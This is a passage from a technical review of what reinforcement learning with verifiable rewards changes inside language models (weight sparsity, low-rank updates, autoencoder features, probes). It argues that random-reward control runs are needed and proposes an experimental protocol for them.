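This mechanism doesn't depend on correct rewards, so a random-reward run with the same learning rate should also leave most weights unchanged. It would probably leave more unchanged than the real run, since its updates cancel more. This is an inference, not a measured result, but other evidence fits it. *The Path Not Taken* reports that most of the sparsity disappeared when the learning rate was raised. Most weights also never changed in the runs that Altaf discarded, which used no rewards, although those runs were trained entirely in 16 bits, which permanently loses small updates.

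The supervised models are a poor control for this claim because supervised training usually has a higher learning rate. A supervised run at the RLVR run's learning rate would be much more informative.

*The Path Not Taken* argues that precision alone can't explain the sparsity, because standard training software keeps its running sums in 32 bits, where small steps add up. But the released file is in 16 bits, so if a weight's total movement over the run is smaller than the rounding step, the file usually shows no change, even if the software added up the movement accurately. The paper's case is stronger on which weights change.

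### The same places in every run

The team compared five RLVR models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, it divided the number of weights that had changed in both by the number that had changed in at least one. In a middle layer, this overlap averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix. It would have been 0.37 to 0.47 if the changes were independent. The changed weights formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

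The chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change. Rounding makes this false, because a small weight needs less movement to register. In a made-up example, half the weights are small and change in 90% of runs, and the other half are large and change in 30%. Each run then changes 60% of all weights, and the usual formula gives a chance overlap of

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 + 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.6} \approx 0.43$$

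But if two runs shared only the sizes of their starting weights, 45% of the weights would change in both runs and 75% would change in at least one, giving an overlap of 0.60 (45/75). Differences in weight size could therefore account for an overlap as large as the observed one, though the example doesn't show that they do.

The team's explanation is that each RLVR step can change the model's output only slightly, that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the step away from their strongest directions, and that rounding hides the smallest changes. When the team rotated parts of the network in a way that changed the weights but not what the network computes, the overlap between runs disappeared. This supports the idea that the starting weights determine where the changes occur, but it doesn't distinguish the team's theory from the simpler explanation based on weight size, because a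 rotation also mixes large weights with small ones.

Under either explanation, a run with coin-flip rewards should change weights in mostly the same places, because it starts from the same weights and takes similarly small steps. This is also an inference, but the team reports that the pattern hardly depends on the data or the algorithm, so it is unlikely to be something the model learned from correct rewards.

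Altaf's runs give a rough idea of how much a control would reproduce, although they used no reinforcement learning. He measured how much the 16 strongest output directions of two updates overlap, on a scale where unrelated directions score 0.02 to 0.04. On his Qwen model, two runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32, and runs on different kinds, such as instructions and Wikipedia, scored 0.20 to 0.22. After subtracting the level for unrelated directions, runs on different kinds of data had about 70% as much overlap as runs on the same kind. On SmolLM2 the figure was only about a quarter, so the share can vary widely between models.

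Which weights change may not matter much for performance. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a randomly chosen 1% of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models and froze the rest. They tried 20 random selections, and nearly all matched or beat training every weight, even though any two selections shared almost no weights. Performance dropped sharply only when they trained about one weight in 10,000 or fewer. If almost any 1% will do, the model could have stored what it learned outside the stripes.

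The comparison was confounded by learning rate, which was 100 times higher in the 1% runs than in full training. If each trained weight moves in proportion to the learning rate, one hundredth as many weights move and each moves 100 times as far, so the whole update is about ten times as large. The 1% runs may therefore have matched full training partly because full training moved the weights less. Every run also had correct rewards, so the random selections control only for which weights are trained. Shao and colleagues found no clear gain from random rewards on Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in this experiment. Training a random 1% of its weights on random rewards would probably fail too, whichever weights were selected.

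Two runs can also change the same parts of a model in different directions. In their study of merging models, Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two reinforcement-learning models trained from the same starting model. The updates were nearly perpendicular in every layer, both for a pair with 1.5 billion weights and for a pair with 7 billion. They suggest that each run learns a different shortcut. However, the models in each pair had different training recipes, and the updates from Altaf's two preference runs had a cosine of only 0.084 even though those runs shared a recipe. A low cosine is normal for updates to so many weights, so it doesn't establish that the models solve problems differently, but it does mean that D may have a tiny denominator in RLVR experiments.

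### One strong direction

Cai, Cao and colleagues (*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, 2025) kept only the strongest direction of the reinforcement learning update in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the starting model. On average, the edited model reached 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy, which is slightly less than 99% of the gain. If training had raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, for example, the edited model would be at 69.3%, with 96.5% of the gain.

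The edit worked much less well after supervised fine-tuning and distillation, so Cai and colleagues consider the result distinctive of reinforcement learning. But their supervised and distilled updates were 10 to 100 times as large as those from reinforcement learning. The difference could come from update size as much as from rewards, and only a supervised run with an equally small update could separate the two explanations.

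*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction stands out in each matrix but that the long tail behind it holds almost all the energy, so "low-rank" is a confusing name for this result. Without the scaling, the strongest direction is too weak to do much. If it holds 4% of the energy, the edit has to multiply it by five, which moves the model five times as far in that direction as training did.

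Ye and colleagues infer that the tail preserves general knowledge, safety and instruction following, because the edit mostly lowered scores for these abilities in the four models that had only RLVR, in one case from 53.4% to 46.7%. The scores may instead have fallen because the edit overshot in one direction. Adding the strongest direction at its original strength, without the tail, would help separate the two explanations.

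Why should one direction dominate the gain at all? Ye and colleagues point out that each token contributes an update of the form

$$\hat{A}\;\delta\, x^{\mathsf T}$$

where Â is the advantage, x is the input to the layer, and δ describes how the token's probability responds to the layer's output. A matrix of this form has exactly one direction. A sum over millions of tokens can have many, however, so the argument is incomplete. It also applies unchanged to coin flips, because the reward enters only through Â, which is a single number.

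A random-reward update would probably also have a strong leading direction, since the one in the half-swapped preference run was almost exactly as strong as the one in the real run. But a control might not reproduce the usefulness of that direction. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a good model for testing this because random rewards raise its score. If the leading direction of the random-reward update recovered that gain and lined up with the leading direction from correct rewards, it would reflect something that many kinds of training bring out in this model.

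Cai and colleagues also report that the strongest direction moves almost in a straight line during training and tracks accuracy closely, with an average R² of 0.91 (1 is a perfect fit). A high R² is weaker evidence than usual here, because the direction has thousands of coordinates and a run has far fewer checkpoints, so a regression can fit well by chance. The better evidence is that early checkpoints predicted later ones with an average error below 5%. Running the same forecast on a control trained without correct rewards would show whether the steady movement comes from the signal or from the optimizer.

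### Features that steering can imitate

Du and colleagues tracked features instead of weights through 600 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all checkpoints together, because autoencoders trained separately have largely different features. About ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the notation around formulas, and the ones that weakened responded to the content of the problems.

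They then added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activations, a method known as steering:

| Measure | Untrained | Steered | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Right answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Answer in the required format, right or wrong | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues report in their summary that steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but these scores imply more than 100% on every measure. They tried four strengths of steering, and the table shows the best of them, which inflates the result. The margins of error for the steered and trained models also overlap widely. Steering reproduces the gain in format, which is most of the total gain.

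Adding random directions didn't have the same effect, so the choice of features matters, and not just any disturbance of the layer would do. But this control doesn't test whether correct rewards were necessary to strengthen these features. A reward for format alone would probably strengthen most of them, since they relate to laying out an answer. It's less certain that coin-flip rewards would, because they don't consistently reinforce any format.

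Du and colleagues put a few worked examples in the untrained model's prompt and measured how the features shifted. The shift had a correlation of 0.46 with the changes from reinforcement learning, while the changes from runs with four different reinforcement-learning algorithms had an average correlation of 0.42 with one another. By this measure, prompting resembled training about as closely as one training run resembled another, even though prompting used no rewards and didn't change the weights. The two figures come from separate analyses, so their ratio isn't a proper value of D, but they suggest that little of this pattern is specific to correct rewards.

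A second set of features is a better candidate for a change that depends on the training signal. Suppressing these features lowered the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, regardless of format, while suppressing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Adding them to the untrained model recovered only 6 points of the roughly 34-point gain. These features stay active throughout the trained model's answer but fade during the untrained model's. Measuring how fast they fade after random-reward training would directly test whether correct rewards sustain them.

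### Flat probes and rotating directions

Probes have given a mostly negative result. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B between steps 200 and 2,600 of its RLVR stage. They altered a number or an operation in an early step of a correct solution, let the model continue, and trained a probe at each checkpoint to detect the error from the activations. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840, with a margin of error of about 0.044. Meanwhile, the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

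A probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer token but near chance at the reasoning steps. The high score at the answer token shows that the method can detect change. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the model's output but not how it represents errors.

This argument has two gaps. First, the earliest checkpoint is from step 200, and in the experiment of Du and colleagues, 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. If OLMo 2 1B changes as quickly, the flat line begins after most of the change is over. Second, training a new probe at each checkpoint tests only whether the information is present, so it would not show whether the information had moved to a different direction.

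*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared probes that separate reasoning questions from factual ones in Qwen3-0.6B before and after GRPO. The probes separated the questions perfectly both times, but the average cosine between the directions before and after was only about 0.45. The perfect scores mean little, since a classifier that sees only the words of each question also scores 0.99. The rotation is more interesting, but it has no control. Nabi used random labels only to check the probe, which scored at chance on them, and trained no comparison model with them. The GRPO model came from a public release, so there was also no second run to show how much the direction varies between seeds.

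For the error probes, the reproduced share is undefined because there was no change to reproduce. For the answer token, a random-reward run would probably reproduce much of the effect. Distinguishing early from late checkpoints requires only that the activations drift consistently, and Laubrock's random-label training changed activations a good deal at the answer position but very little at the text tokens. A probe trained on one run and tested on the other could show whether the drift at the answer token is the same under random and real rewards.

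### Two identical models are a weak null

Some studies do test whether their tools find differences that aren't there. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, developed a variant of the crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one list of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and the relative length of those vectors shows which model uses it:

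$$R = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{fine-tuned}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature. To check the method, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The values for all the features set aside to capture possible differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not falsely identify any feature as specific to one copy.

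Running the tool on two identical copies of a model is a useful check, but it can't replace a control run. Identical copies produce identical activations for the same text, so this check measures only how often the tool reports a difference when nothing has changed. Any training changes the activations, and a sensitive tool should detect those changes whether or not the training taught the target. A comparison with a control run is needed to measure how often the tool reports real changes that have nothing to do with the target.

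Kassem and colleagues partly make up for this with steering. When they strengthened a feature from a model that had learned false facts about baking, the model's answers to unrelated questions began to include oven temperatures. Generic training is unlikely to produce that effect. Such evidence is harder to get for reasoning, because a feature that makes a model lay out its steps neatly can also raise its score.

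### No study with both kinds of reward

A limited search found no study of reasoning training that reports the same internal measure for a correct-reward run and a matched random-reward run, so the predictions above appear to be untested.

Three studies each have part of what is needed. Mao and colleagues trained the same OLMo 2 checkpoints with correct rewards and with coin-flip rewards, but they mainly report scores. Yan and colleagues measured the internals of a proposed memorization circuit in detail, but only in models trained with spurious rewards. Schulz measured how both twins respond to further training, with exactly matched rewards, but on a two-button game. Applying one study's measurements to another's models would already be a large improvement.

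### A protocol

A direct test could use two starting models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under random rewards, so it can show whether the same gain comes with the same internal change. The OLMo 2 7B checkpoint from the end of pretraining improves greatly under correct rewards and on average very little under random ones, which makes it the better model for finding changes that need the signal. Each would go through four kinds of training:

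| Training | Which answers earn a reward | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Real run | Correct ones | – |
| Coin flip | Each with probability one half | Optimization and prompts |
| Shuffled | As many as are correct, chosen at random within each prompt | How often a prompt produces an update |
| Format only | Any with a readable final answer | Learning the answer format |

Each kind needs about eight runs because random-reward runs differ so much. Using eight separate sets of prompts would avoid the shared-data problem in the preference experiment. Run 1 of every kind would use the first set, run 2 the second, and so on. For D, researchers would compare only runs with different prompt sets, so that no comparison benefits from shared data.

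One can also test significance in this design by swapping the labels "real" and "coin flip" within prompt sets and recalculating the result for each labeling. Eight sets give 2⁸, or 256, labelings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.4%. With four sets it would be 6%, so even a perfect separation would not reach the usual 5% threshold.

All runs should use the same number of steps, learning rate, group size and clipping rule, and should store their weights in 32 bits. They should save checkpoints at fixed steps, including step 0 and several before step 50. Researchers should not use test scores to choose a checkpoint. The runs will still differ in how many prompts produce an update and in how much the weights change. Researchers should record both, and compare the runs once at equal steps and once at points where the weights have changed by the same amount.

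The measurements should cover several levels:

- **Weights:** the share that changed, before and after rounding to 16 bits; the overlap in location, against a chance level that accounts for the size of each weight; stable rank; and the cosine between updates.
- **Activations:** changes in the features of one autoencoder trained on all the runs together, and the loss in accuracy when a probe trained on one run reads another. Every model should read the same fixed texts, so that differences in what the models write don't affect the comparison.
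- **Function:** accuracy on newly generated problems, graded with and without the required format, before and after researchers undo the change in question.

A change would count as signal-specific if the real runs agree with one another clearly more than with any of the controls, so that D is well below 1. Undoing the change in the real model should also lower accuracy on new problems, in any answer format, more than undoing an equally large change of another kind. The features that Du and colleagues found to sustain arithmetic are good candidates to test first.

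If the coin-flip or shuffled runs fell within the range of the eight real runs and D were close to 1, that would be evidence against a signal-specific change. If only the format-only runs met these conditions, the change would be attributable to the answer format. The coin-flip runs will probably reproduce the sparsity and location of the change, and the format-only runs will probably reproduce the layout features.

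S could also be near 1 while D is near 0. That would mean that any kind of training changes the model by about the same amount, but the rewards determine the direction. This happened with the swapped preferences, at least for the second real run. If the real runs are nearly perpendicular to one another, as the models in the merging study were, the cosine can't show whether the control reproduces the change. The features, the probes and the effect of undoing the change would then have to be used instead.
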